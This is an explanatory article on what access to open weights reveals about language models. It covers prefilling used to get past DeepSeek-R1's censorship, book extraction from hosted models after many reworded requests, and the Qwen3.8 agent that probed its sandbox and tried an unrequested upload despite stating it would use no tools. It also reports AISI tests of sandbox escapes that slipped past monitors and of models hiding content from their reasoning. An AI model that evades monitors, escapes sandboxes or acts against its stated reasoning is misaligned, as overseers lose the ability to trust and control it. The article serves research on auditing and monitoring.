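A hosted model's output may differ because of the host's settings, which are hard to rule out. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest hosts choose their own temperatures, token cutoffs and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. Some tests try to ignore these settings. The one in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of swaps to a different base model and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of cases where only the model's reasoning effort had changed.

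A trivial formatting difference can make a hosted model fail this kind of check. In Zhu and colleagues' study, Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service failed the MMD test in every trial because each reply was missing a space at the start. When the researchers restored the space, the failure rate fell to 21%.

Sometimes the local copy is at fault. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, describes an attempt to reproduce Kimi K2's tool calling. The local copy did worse than the API run by Moonshot, the model's developer, until the chat templates were updated. A tester who used that copy as the reference could have blamed a host that ran the model correctly. Downloaded files can also be defective, as *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents for quantized models in public registries. Before accusing a host, a tester should check the local copy against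 the developer's API or a second copy that runs on different software.

### What customers of closed models can check

Outsiders have no reference weights for a closed model such as GPT-5, but they can compare a reseller's replies with those from the developer's own API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for three unofficial resellers, mostly with closed models. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a test of the model's identity. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. This comparison can't show whether Google's own API runs the model it names.

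When the developer's own API is in doubt, outsiders can compare it with its past behavior. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made the largest such comparison in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, covering 189 endpoints from 10 providers and both open and closed models. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

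Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned token probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a way to monitor many of the others. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token, because even a small change to the model tends to break the tie. Over 23 days they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI explained one of them in its public changelog, which states that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

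A tester who notices a change in a hosted open-weight model can check whether the old or the new version matches the published weights. Customers of a closed model have no published weights to check against, so monitoring wouldn't reveal a quantized version that the developer had served unchanged from the first day.

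## What control over text generation makes visible

The tests in the last section used a model's words to identify it. Testers can also use the same control over text generation to look for behavior that would almost never appear in ordinary use.

A local user can generate as many replies as their hardware and time allow. They can see the probability the model gives each token, including tokens it didn't write. They can remove the chat template and have the model continue plain text or generate text without any prompt. They can also write the first words of the model's reply or reasoning themselves, which is called prefilling.

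Hosted services offer some of this. Customers can draw repeated samples through any API, but the cost adds up quickly. At $10 per million tokens, 300,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each would cost $3,000. Token probabilities are harder to get. OpenAI's API can return them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, but mostly not for its reasoning models, and Anthropic's API has not offered them. Chat APIs that report probabilities do so only for text the model has just generated, so a customer can't submit a page of a novel and find out how likely the model was to write it.

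The other two capabilities have become rarer. OpenAI scheduled the last of its older models that continue plain text, without a chat format, for shutdown in September 2026. Anthropic let customers prefill Claude's replies for years, but its API began rejecting such requests with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also publish weights, have offered prefilling on their APIs.

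### How many samples a rare behavior needs

Suppose a model does something unwanted with probability p each time it is called. The chance that n independent calls all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs this to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A tester needs about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 calls. The chance is 63% after 100,000 calls and less than 10% after 10,000.

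The same formula works in reverse. If a tester makes n calls and never sees the behavior, its rate is probably below 3/n. A thousand clean replies therefore show only that the rate is probably under 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 incidents a day in a service that handles a million calls. This also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones that matter. If the behavior appears only when the model is working as a programming agent, trivia questions won't reveal it, however many the tester asks.

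Token probabilities can sometimes replace all this sampling. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the text before it. A local model can compute all these token probabilities in a single pass, without generating any text.

The table shows the result for a passage of 50 tokens, or roughly 35 to 40 English words. The average in the first column is the geometric mean, which gives the passage's probability when raised to the 50th power.

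| Average probability per token | Probability of the whole passage | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | about 580 |
| 0.794 | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) | about 300,000 |

Small differences per token add up to very large ones over a passage. In the last row, one pass through the model replaces 300,000 attempts.

The shortcut only works if the tester knows the exact words to look for, so it is well suited to checking whether a model has memorized a book. It is much less useful for a question such as whether a model ever tries to upload files, because the model could write such a command in thousands of ways, and the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

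### Books in the weights

Authors and publishers have sued AI companies for using their books as training data, and the parties dispute, among other things, how much of those books the models retain. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley et al., 2025) measured this for 200 books and 14 models.

Researchers tested for memorization by cutting books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, giving the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A high probability is strong evidence of memorization, because a novel could continue in an enormous number of ways over 50 tokens. For the probability to reach one half, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 0.986 on average, far higher than it would if it had only learned to write like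 the author.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. For 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book, it would reproduce the next 50 tokens at least half the time. Cooper and colleagues also extracted nearly the whole book word for word, starting from only its first few words and using a method with no randomness.

So neither side in the lawsuits gets a general answer. Whether Llama memorizes books depends on the book and the model, and an average rate across all 200 books would hide the one book that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost entirely.

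With hosted models, researchers have to get the model to output the text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, asked four hosted models to continue a book from its opening and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the researchers recovered 76.8% and 70.3% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after many altered versions of the request. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

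The 95.8% result shows, without access to the weights, that a hosted model can memorize nearly all of a book. The 4% result for GPT-4.1 is much harder to interpret because it is only a minimum. The model may have memorized little of the book, or it may have memorized all of it and refused to output the rest. With the weights, a researcher could score the remaining pages even if the model wouldn't generate them.

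### What gpt-oss writes when nobody asks it anything

Memorization tests require a text that researchers suspect the model has memorized. When they don't know what to look for, they can run the model without a prompt and see what it writes.

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models without their training data or a version from before they were trained as chat and reasoning models. The same month, the researcher Jack Morris had the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, generate about 10 million texts from an empty prompt. Hardly any looked like web pages or conversations with a chatbot. The model mostly wrote in English about mathematics and programming, often inventing a problem and then reasoning through it. One programming puzzle about dominoes came up more than 5,000 times.

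That is about one text in 2,000, a very high rate for one particular puzzle when the model could have written about anything. Morris took the output as a sign that OpenAI had trained the model heavily, by trial and error, to solve the kinds of tasks in reasoning benchmarks. This seems plausible, and OpenAI describes the training data as focused on science, mathematics and code. But text generated from an empty prompt probably reflects the last stages of training much more than the first, so its proportions are not a reliable breakdown of all the training data. Web pages could make up most of that data and still almost never appear in the output.

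A second clue came from the model's vocabulary. Developers build this list of tokens by running a program that finds common strings in a large collection of text and gives each its own token, so an odd token means an odd string was common somewhere in that collection. *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025) also examined the numbers that represent each token inside gpt-oss. Training tends to leave these numbers small for tokens the model never encounters. The non-English tokens with unusually large numbers included Chinese phrases that advertise pornography and gambling sites.

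Those phrases probably appeared in the training data, not only in the text used to build the vocabulary. They may not have come from the sites themselves. The essay suggests the code-sharing site GitHub as one possible source, and lists of spam phrases to block would contain the same strings. The vocabulary is public and its oddities were already known from GPT-4o, but reading the numbers the model stores for each token requires access to its weights.

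### Supplying DeepSeek-R1's first thoughts

Prefilling lets a tester start a response at a point the model would rarely or never reach on its own. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, used it on DeepSeek-R1 within days of the model's release. Many early users who asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests had received a reply saying that the model did not know how to approach the question and offering to chat about mathematics instead.

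Rager and Bau asked the same question but began the model's reasoning with the words "I know this." R1 continued with a detailed account of students and workers demanding free speech and an end to corruption, then martial law, and a death toll that it put in the thousands. The researchers call the technique thought token forcing.

The three words supplied to the model mentioned neither students nor martial law, so that information was already in its weights. Naseh and colleagues later used the same method on other forbidden subjects and usually got full answers.

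The second experiment is weaker evidence. Rager and Bau began R1's reasoning with a claim that the model had been trained to avoid sensitive topics and the start of a numbered list of things not to mention. R1 filled in the list with the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong, and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang, among other topics. In Chinese it produced broader entries, such as any misconduct involving the Chinese government.

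The researchers point out that they suggested none of these topics, but their question was about Tiananmen, and they had prefilled a statement that a list existed. A model with no such rule might well continue the sentence with a plausible list of subjects that a Chinese chatbot would avoid, because such lists are easy to find in news articles. The obvious control is to give the same words to a model that no Chinese company trained. Rager and Bau call the lists highly suggestive but say that they don't yet fully understand how the lists relate to the model's behavior.

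A better check is to use the method on a model whose forbidden topics are already known. In a later paper, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Bau and two colleagues tested it on Tulu-3-8B, whose safety training data is public, and recovered 31 of its 36 forbidden topics. They also ran the method on a hosted Claude Haiku model, which at the time still accepted prefilled replies.

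One drawback of such audits is that developers read them and could block the techniques they describe. Rager and Bau note that a developer could train a model to resist prefilling without removing the censorship that prefilling exposed.

### Qwen3.8 and the storage bucket in Beijing

In October 2026, prefilling became part of a public dispute about whether a Chinese open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send data to China. The model is an early preview of the design for Qwen4. It has 125 billion weights but uses only 6 billion for each token, so it runs fast for its size. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) describes running heavily quantized copies on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. A German report on the dispute, also titled *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026), says users had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than three million times by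 late October.

The accusation came from Cohere, a Canadian competitor, whose *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on October 26, disputes the idea that data can't leave a company's servers if the model runs on them. The idea is right for a plain chatbot, because a model only produces text, and text can't open a network connection. But an agent is a model connected to software that executes the commands it writes. If that software has internet access, the model in effect has it too.

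Cohere was running the model through CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the work of a security analyst. The model's defensive task was to write a rule to detect a malicious file being downloaded with curl, a command-line tool for transferring files, and then executed.

In *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, Constantin (2026) describes one run in which the model behaved differently. It listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its DNS settings, which determine how the machine looks up internet addresses. It then tried to upload a test string to a storage bucket (a named container for files) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, although it had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox, a closed test environment, had no outside connection.

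The command would not have sent anything sensitive. It carried a fixed test string, not the file list or the DNS settings (Franzen, 2026, *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*).

Cohere put the rate at less than one call in 100,000. When it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. This shows only that the prompt doesn't trigger an upload every time. A single re-run would almost always be free of uploads if the true rate were one in 100,000, but it would also be free of them half the time if the prompt caused an upload half the time.

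The rate is uncertain. Cohere has published one trace of an attempted upload. If that was the only one in 100,000 calls, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 4 million. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent steps a week might see up to 100 such calls. The multiplication is right, but the estimate assumes that the service's customers use the model as Cohere did in its tests.

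### Starting the command for the model

A behavior this rare is very hard to study by waiting for it to occur, so Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own earlier trace and the start of a command, then sampled hundreds of continuations from each point. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to reach an internal address where servers on the big cloud platforms get their temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials, though its sandbox contained none.

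Cohere then added one flag to the unfinished command, which makes the tool save a download to disk. The share of continuations with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

These percentages are far higher than one in 100,000 because they answer a different question. The natural rate of a behavior that passes through some particular text is

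how often the model writes that text by itself × how often the behavior follows it

and then the tester would have to add every other route to the same behavior. Prefilling sets the first factor to 1 and measures the second. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the model would start such a download command in one run out of 10,000 and that a watchlisted host followed 23% of the time. The natural rate by this route would be about 2 in 100,000. If the model would start the command in one run out of 10 million, the rate would be about 2 in 100 million, and Cohere's prefilled result would look exactly the same.

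The jump to 92% is also less surprising than it sounds, because a command to save a download needs something to download, and nearly any competent model would write an address next. The model's choice of addresses is more informative. Before Cohere added the flag, watchlisted hosts appeared in about one in eight of the continuations that contained an address (0.5% out of 4%), and afterward in one in four (23% out of 92%). So of the 46-fold rise in watchlisted hosts, a factor of 23 comes from the model writing an address more often and a factor of 2 from its choice of hosts. The factor of 2 is uncertain, since 0.5% of a few hundred samples is a handful of replies at most.

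Cornelißen adds that the script Cohere released executes nothing and starts generating just before the address. He also notes that the 64 addresses it generated include placeholders and Amazon and Microsoft hosts. Cohere replies that the original upload attempt happened without any such help. This is true, and it is why the single trace matters more than the percentages.

Prefilled rates are more useful for comparing models. If two models receive the same words and continue them differently, the tester didn't cause the difference by choosing those words. Franzen points out that Cohere published no such comparison with Llama, gpt-oss, DeepSeek or its own models.

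Others soon made a narrower comparison. Foma (2026), a blog written by an AI agent, summarizes several follow-ups, including the security company Zenity's repeat of the prefilling experiment. Zenity found the Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 completions (0.8%) by Qwen3.8-27B, a sibling of the model that Cohere tested, and in none by two older Qwen3.6 models. This suggests that the address isn't just something any model would write after such a prompt, though Zenity compared only Alibaba models.

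Other evidence doesn't depend on prefilling. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, searched the records of its earlier tests and found requests to the Alibaba proxy from three Qwen3.8 models and none from the Qwen3.7 models. In 512 runs of Qwen3.8-27B, another team blocked the network and returned a fake "forbidden" response when the model tried to open a web page. The model then tried the proxy in 74 runs (14.5%). This rate is also conditional, but web-browsing agents get "forbidden" responses all the time, so it is a better guide to ordinary use than a rate that depends on words the model might never write. The addresses all followed one memorized pattern, and none contained any part of the page the model had been trying to read.

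Another team saw no uploads in 170 sandboxed runs, but this does little to contradict Cohere. If uploads happen once in 100,000 runs, the chance of seeing one in 170 runs is about 0.2%. Seeing none only shows that the rate is probably below 2%.

### A leftover from training?

Many researchers thought Cohere had found an accident. Adam Karvonen of Truthful AI, who also led the *DiFR* work on checking hosted models, called the report "overblown" and guessed the behavior was "a training artifact", according to Franzen. Companies train agents by having them practice tasks in sandboxes. If Alibaba's sandboxes stored files in Alibaba Cloud buckets, a model that practiced there might occasionally write the same commands elsewhere. The AI developer Eugene Cheah asked whether anyone would be suspicious of a Cohere model that generated code pointing back to Cohere's own training environment.

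Other critics suggested that the model was producing harmless activity to test its detection rule. This explanation fits less well, because the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by execution, and the model attempted an upload.

Follow-up findings mostly support the explanation that the behavior is left over from training. According to Foma, the invented addresses that Vals AI found contained dates from the period when the models may have been in training. When Franzen queried the Beijing bucket, Alibaba Cloud replied that it didn't exist. That would be strange for a working collection point, although the bucket might have existed when Cohere ran its test. Cohere says the behavior could be either a training leftover or something built in on purpose, but no one has produced evidence that it was deliberate.

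Cohere had reasons to publicize the alarming interpretation. It competes with Alibaba for business customers, promotes its own security practices in the post and calls on governments to set rules about where models come from. It has also announced a plan to acquire AISLE so it can sell AI security to companies and governments. None of this makes the trace false, and Cohere released it with the script for its prefilling experiment, so anyone with the hardware can check the 23% and the 92%. The figure of one in 100,000 rests on Cohere's own test records, and an outsider would need to run roughly 300,000 agent tasks to confirm it.

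More samples would give a more precise rate but wouldn't identify the cause, because a leftover habit and a deliberate one could produce the same commands at the same frequency. Records of the sandboxes in which Alibaba trained the model would probably identify it, but they don't come with the weights. Alibaba had not responded to Franzen's request for comment when the story ran.

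## What the full reasoning text shows, and what it leaves out

In the run that started the dispute over Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then called one. Cohere could read that sentence because it was running the weights itself. A customer of a leading closed model would probably never have seen it. But since the model didn't do what it wrote, access to the full text doesn't settle how far anyone can rely on it.

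### What hosted services return instead

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold raw reasoning, the full text that a model writes before its answer, from ordinary API customers. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns it. Customers can get a summary written by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return this summary by default. Newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return an empty field unless the customer requests the summary.

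According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, its API also doesn't expose the raw reasoning text. It includes a summary only on request, and customers may first have to verify their organization. For the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series, Google also provides only a summary, and only if the customer turns it on.

| Model | Full reasoning text | Summary | Length of the full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
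| Newer Claude models | Never | On request | Part of the billed total |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | Never | On request, for models that support it | Reported |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 | Never | On request | Reported |
| Open-weight model run locally | Always | Only if the user makes one | The user can count it |

Customers pay for all the reasoning, including the part they can't read.

In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model is asked what the capital of France is. The summary of the model's reasoning is about 75 words long and includes a remark that it might be nice to add a hint of Paris's charm. The answer is six words long and adds nothing of the kind. A customer can't tell whether the model considered the addition and dropped it, or whether the software that wrote the summary introduced the idea.

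Anthropic says it summarizes reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI gives no reason in its guide for hiding the text, but it describes a related restriction, on carrying reasoning over between models or accounts, as a safeguard against distillation. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) say that providers hide the text because competitors could train their own models on it, and because it can contain private data, or harmful details that the final answer leaves out. The worry about copying is realistic, since DeepSeek trained its distilled models on R1's reasoning.

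Critics answer that a summary loses what an overseer most needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that it may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that show how confident a model was, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They didn't test any provider's summaries. Measuring the loss requires both the summary and the original reasoning. Outsiders could get both by having a second model summarize an open-weight model's reasoning, though the results might not apply to the summarizers that Anthropic or OpenAI use.

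Hiding the reasoning text has not fully protected it. In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from all three providers.

### Reasons stated and reasons missing

Open reasoning has let outsiders study political censorship in more than a model's final answers. For example, Wired found an instruction in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to avoid mentioning certain events. A final answer that left those events out would not have revealed that the model had written itself this instruction.

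The reasoning was empty in the censored replies that Naseh and colleagues collected from R1, so the full text gave no reason for the censorship. But the empty reasoning was itself a sign of censorship, because R1 normally reasons at length. A program can also count empty reasoning blocks much more easily than it can recognize evasive answers.

A customer of a hosted service might also be able to notice when a model skips reasoning on one subject, even without seeing the reasoning text. OpenAI and Google report how many tokens the model used for reasoning, so the customer could look for a sudden drop to zero. They would need to compare the count with those for equally easy questions on other subjects, since models also skip reasoning when a question is simple. On newer Claude models, an empty summary field doesn't show that the model skipped reasoning, because the field is empty by default.

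The reasons R1 did write down are harder to interpret than the missing ones. The instruction to avoid certain events may have caused the omission, or R1 may have learned to write such lines alongside evasive answers it would have given anyway. The same doubt applies to Rager and Bau's list of forbidden topics, which is even harder to interpret because they had supplied its opening words.

### Visible, faithful and useful to a monitor

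Li and colleagues separate several properties that discussions of reasoning text often run together. Three of them matter most here:

- **Visibility:** an observer can see some reasoning text. This is purely a matter of disclosure, and the text may still be wrong or incomplete.
- **Faithfulness:** the text reflects the computation that produces the output. For a given step, this requires that the model's activations represent the step's content and that this representation helps cause the output.
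- **Monitorability:** a monitor, meaning a person or program that checks the model, can detect a particular behavior in new cases better than a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common label. The same text may be enough for one monitor and not for another.

Cohere could see Qwen's sentence about using no tools, but it is unclear whether the sentence was faithful. The model may have been about to answer directly when it sampled an unlikely token that opened a tool call, in which case the sentence was accurate when the model wrote it. The sentence may instead have been a stock phrase that had no influence on what followed. The behavior was rare, which is consistent with both explanations.

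With local access, a tester can check whether a sentence in the trace influenced the model's decision to call a tool. The tester would give the model the trace up to and including that sentence, measure how likely a tool call is to come next, then delete the sentence or reverse its meaning and measure again. If the probability hardly changed, the sentence had little influence on the decision. Outsiders could try this on the trace that Cohere published. On the leading hosted services, customers cannot read or edit such a sentence.

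A monitor that read only the reasoning would have been reassured by the sentence, but the commands alone would have revealed the attempted upload. A monitor that read both could also have flagged the contradiction between them, so the sentence would have been useful as a warning because it was false.

### A jury that had the answer key

Li and colleagues tested these properties on three open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The DeepSeek sizes match those of distilled versions of R1, not R1 itself. The first of their two studies used 200 tasks in which a model reads code and decides whether it has a security flaw, what type of flaw it is and whether an attacker could exploit it.

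The researchers first looked for the stated reasoning inside DeepSeek-14B. They fed the model its own earlier reasoning, recorded its activations, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from those activations whether the reasoning included steps such as identifying a flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the model had just read the reasoning, and classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have been picking up what the model had read rather than how it had reached its verdict.

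The researchers therefore intervened on the model's activations, which an ordinary API does not expose. While the model wrote a new analysis, they held the pattern that the probe used to detect "identifies a flaw" at an average strength. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, whereas doing the same with five random patterns changed between 5 and 11. Of the 27 analyses that had originally identified a flaw, 13 no longer did. The p-values were 0.051 and 0.034, so this is modest evidence that the written step corresponds to something that influences the answer.

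The monitor often misjudged the models' analyses. Li and colleagues used a jury of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1, and gave it the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. The jury graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. On DeepSeek-14B's analyses, it matched the human grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across all three models being graded, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

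One mistake concerned a program that sets aside enough memory for two copies of a piece of text. DeepSeek-14B claimed that a null character, which marks the end of a text, could appear early and make the program underestimate the text's length, so that copying it would overflow the memory. The jury accepted this unanimously. Two human reviewers rejected it because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the function that measures the length, so they can't copy more than it counted.

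Missing information can't explain the jury's failure, because an independent expert given the same material agreed moderately with the original human grades (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The jury's kappa with either person was about 0.15. Stricter grading rules didn't help, and the jury then marked almost nothing as correct.

Monitors may still be able to use reasoning text in other cases. Judging whether a technical argument is sound is harder than noticing that a model has announced a plan to cheat, and a stronger jury might do better than this one. But if an audit gives its monitor the full reasoning and finds few problems, the monitor may have missed others.

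### Hints that change an answer

Researchers also use open reasoning to look for influences that the model doesn't mention. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as one attributing an answer to an authority. If the model's answer changes, they read the reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

Comparing answers works on any hosted model. The last step needs the raw reasoning text, because if a summary doesn't mention the hint, the summarizer may have left it out.

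Li and colleagues' second study used hints of this kind on questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard knowledge tests. Its main data set had 1,592 rows, but the closer analyses used a much smaller set of cases. A monitor that read the reasoning correctly distinguished cases where the answer had changed from cases where it hadn't, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. The study therefore doesn't show that the reasoning text added anything.

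The researchers also could not find out how the hint worked. They ran seven kinds of analysis on the model's internals, and none isolated a compact mechanism, such as one pattern in the activations or one location in the network. The computation may be spread across the model, or their methods may have missed a compact mechanism. The monitor in the hint study succeeded even though nobody had established whether the reasoning was faithful, while the one in the security study failed despite some evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

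### Right answers after wrong steps

A program usually can't check whether a page of ordinary prose reasoning is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using artificial arithmetic problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and how each depends on the others.

A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of two kinds in each manatee, then asks how many organs the marsh has. The model writes one step per quantity, and a checker verifies that each step uses the right inputs and gets the arithmetic right. If a marsh has 21 manatees with 21 salivary glands each, a model could add the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of other organs in a manatee. It would get the right total from a meaningless step, and someone checking only the arithmetic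 would miss the error.

The researchers trained small models, with 124 million weights, from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, correct answers and valid reasoning nearly always occurred together. When the researchers tried longer problems, 31.6% of the correct answers on the hardest ones followed reasoning that failed the check. In more than half of those failures, the form and arithmetic were correct, and the only mistake was in which quantities the reasoning used. The models had learned only from valid reasoning, and nothing in their training rewarded them for hiding anything.

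In the next experiments, the researchers deliberately damaged the training reasoning. They trained some models on reasoning with some of the words shuffled, and others on reasoning from a different problem.

| Reasoning used in training | Correct answers, up to 15 operations | Correct answers, 23 operations | Valid reasoning in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 58.0% | Nearly always at first, less often on harder problems |
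| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 60.1% | Never |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 17.4% | Never |

The 81.7% is less impressive than it looks because short problems dominate the average. On problems with 15 operations, accuracy falls to about 20%, not far above the 15% a model would get by always answering zero. The shuffled case is more striking because those models matched the ones trained on valid reasoning, even on the longest problems, without ever writing reasoning that passed.

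These are tiny models solving one kind of puzzle, so the percentages are not direct evidence about DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3.8. But the way developers train large models is a reason to expect something similar in them. Puduppully and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental relative of R1, by rewarding correct answers and the right format, regardless of the content of the reasoning. This kind of training favors whatever text helps the model reach the answer, even if that text is not a valid argument for it.

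A model that writes an invalid step may still have computed the answer internally and described the process poorly. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and they avoid concluding that written reasoning doesn't matter. But their result weakens the common inference that a correct answer means the reasoning above it is sound, especially on problems unlike those in training.

### What privileged readers of closed models see

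Some outsiders see more of closed models than customers do. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, analyzed the raw reasoning of a large group of interacting agents. According to Puduppully and colleagues, METR reported that agents had coordinated and recruited others into risky experiments, and that one had considered sacrificing its own success for the group. Such claims depend on reading the raw text correctly, and other researchers can check that reading only if they can see the text too.

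The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

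AISI says monitors review an agent's actions and "reasoning text". That term could mean raw reasoning or a provider's summary, and it doesn't show which one AISI's own testers had for each closed model. The difference matters more in some tests than in others.

Access to the full reasoning text matters least when testing what models can do without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty. If a model can do that much without writing it down, the decisive steps of a task may never appear in its reasoning text, and then the full text is no better than a summary for finding them.

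Ordinary customers can't run this test by turning off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs reject such requests. With a local model, a tester can insert an empty reasoning block to make the model answer at once.

In AISI's second test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The result is much harder to interpret without the raw text, because a summarizer could also have left the content out. The length of the reasoning suggests that AISI had raw text for at least some models, since a summary is unlikely to be that long. The test measured whether models could omit content when told to, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do so in ordinary use.

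In a third test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The test can't show how many of the others the monitor would have caught if it had seen the reasoning. AISI ran the test on a pre-release version with the safeguards off, which no customer could have done.

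AISI also looked for signs that models recognize tests. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This makes good behavior in such a test weaker evidence of behavior elsewhere, especially since AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored. But as with Qwen's remark about tools, it is unclear what a remark about being tested shows. A model might make one out of habit and act no differently, or recognize a test without mentioning it. With an open-weight model, outsiders can count such remarks in the full text, delete them and see whether the model's behavior changes. The public can't repeat AISI's count on Mythos 5.2, because customers see only another model's summary of its reasoning.

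Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading models' reasoning is an imperfect and possibly fragile way to monitor them. They still recommended that developers invest in it and consider how their training decisions affect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined some of those decisions. Models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better before they learn to reason, or if they have certain architectures. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and training on text that models generated can make it easier for a model to control what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

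Developers of open-weight models use many of the same training methods, so their models' reasoning may also become less informative, even though anyone can read all of it. OpenAI says that actions and activations can be monitored too. Customers of a hosted service can see some of a model's actions, but they need the weights or special access to read its activations.

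## What abliteration studies show about refusal and the behavior beneath it

Someone with a model's weights can both read and change its activations, then see whether the model behaves differently. Refusal suits this kind of experiment because refusals are easy to count.

### Directions in a model's activations

The activations at any one step of a model's computation form a list, usually of thousands of numbers. The numbers are also the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

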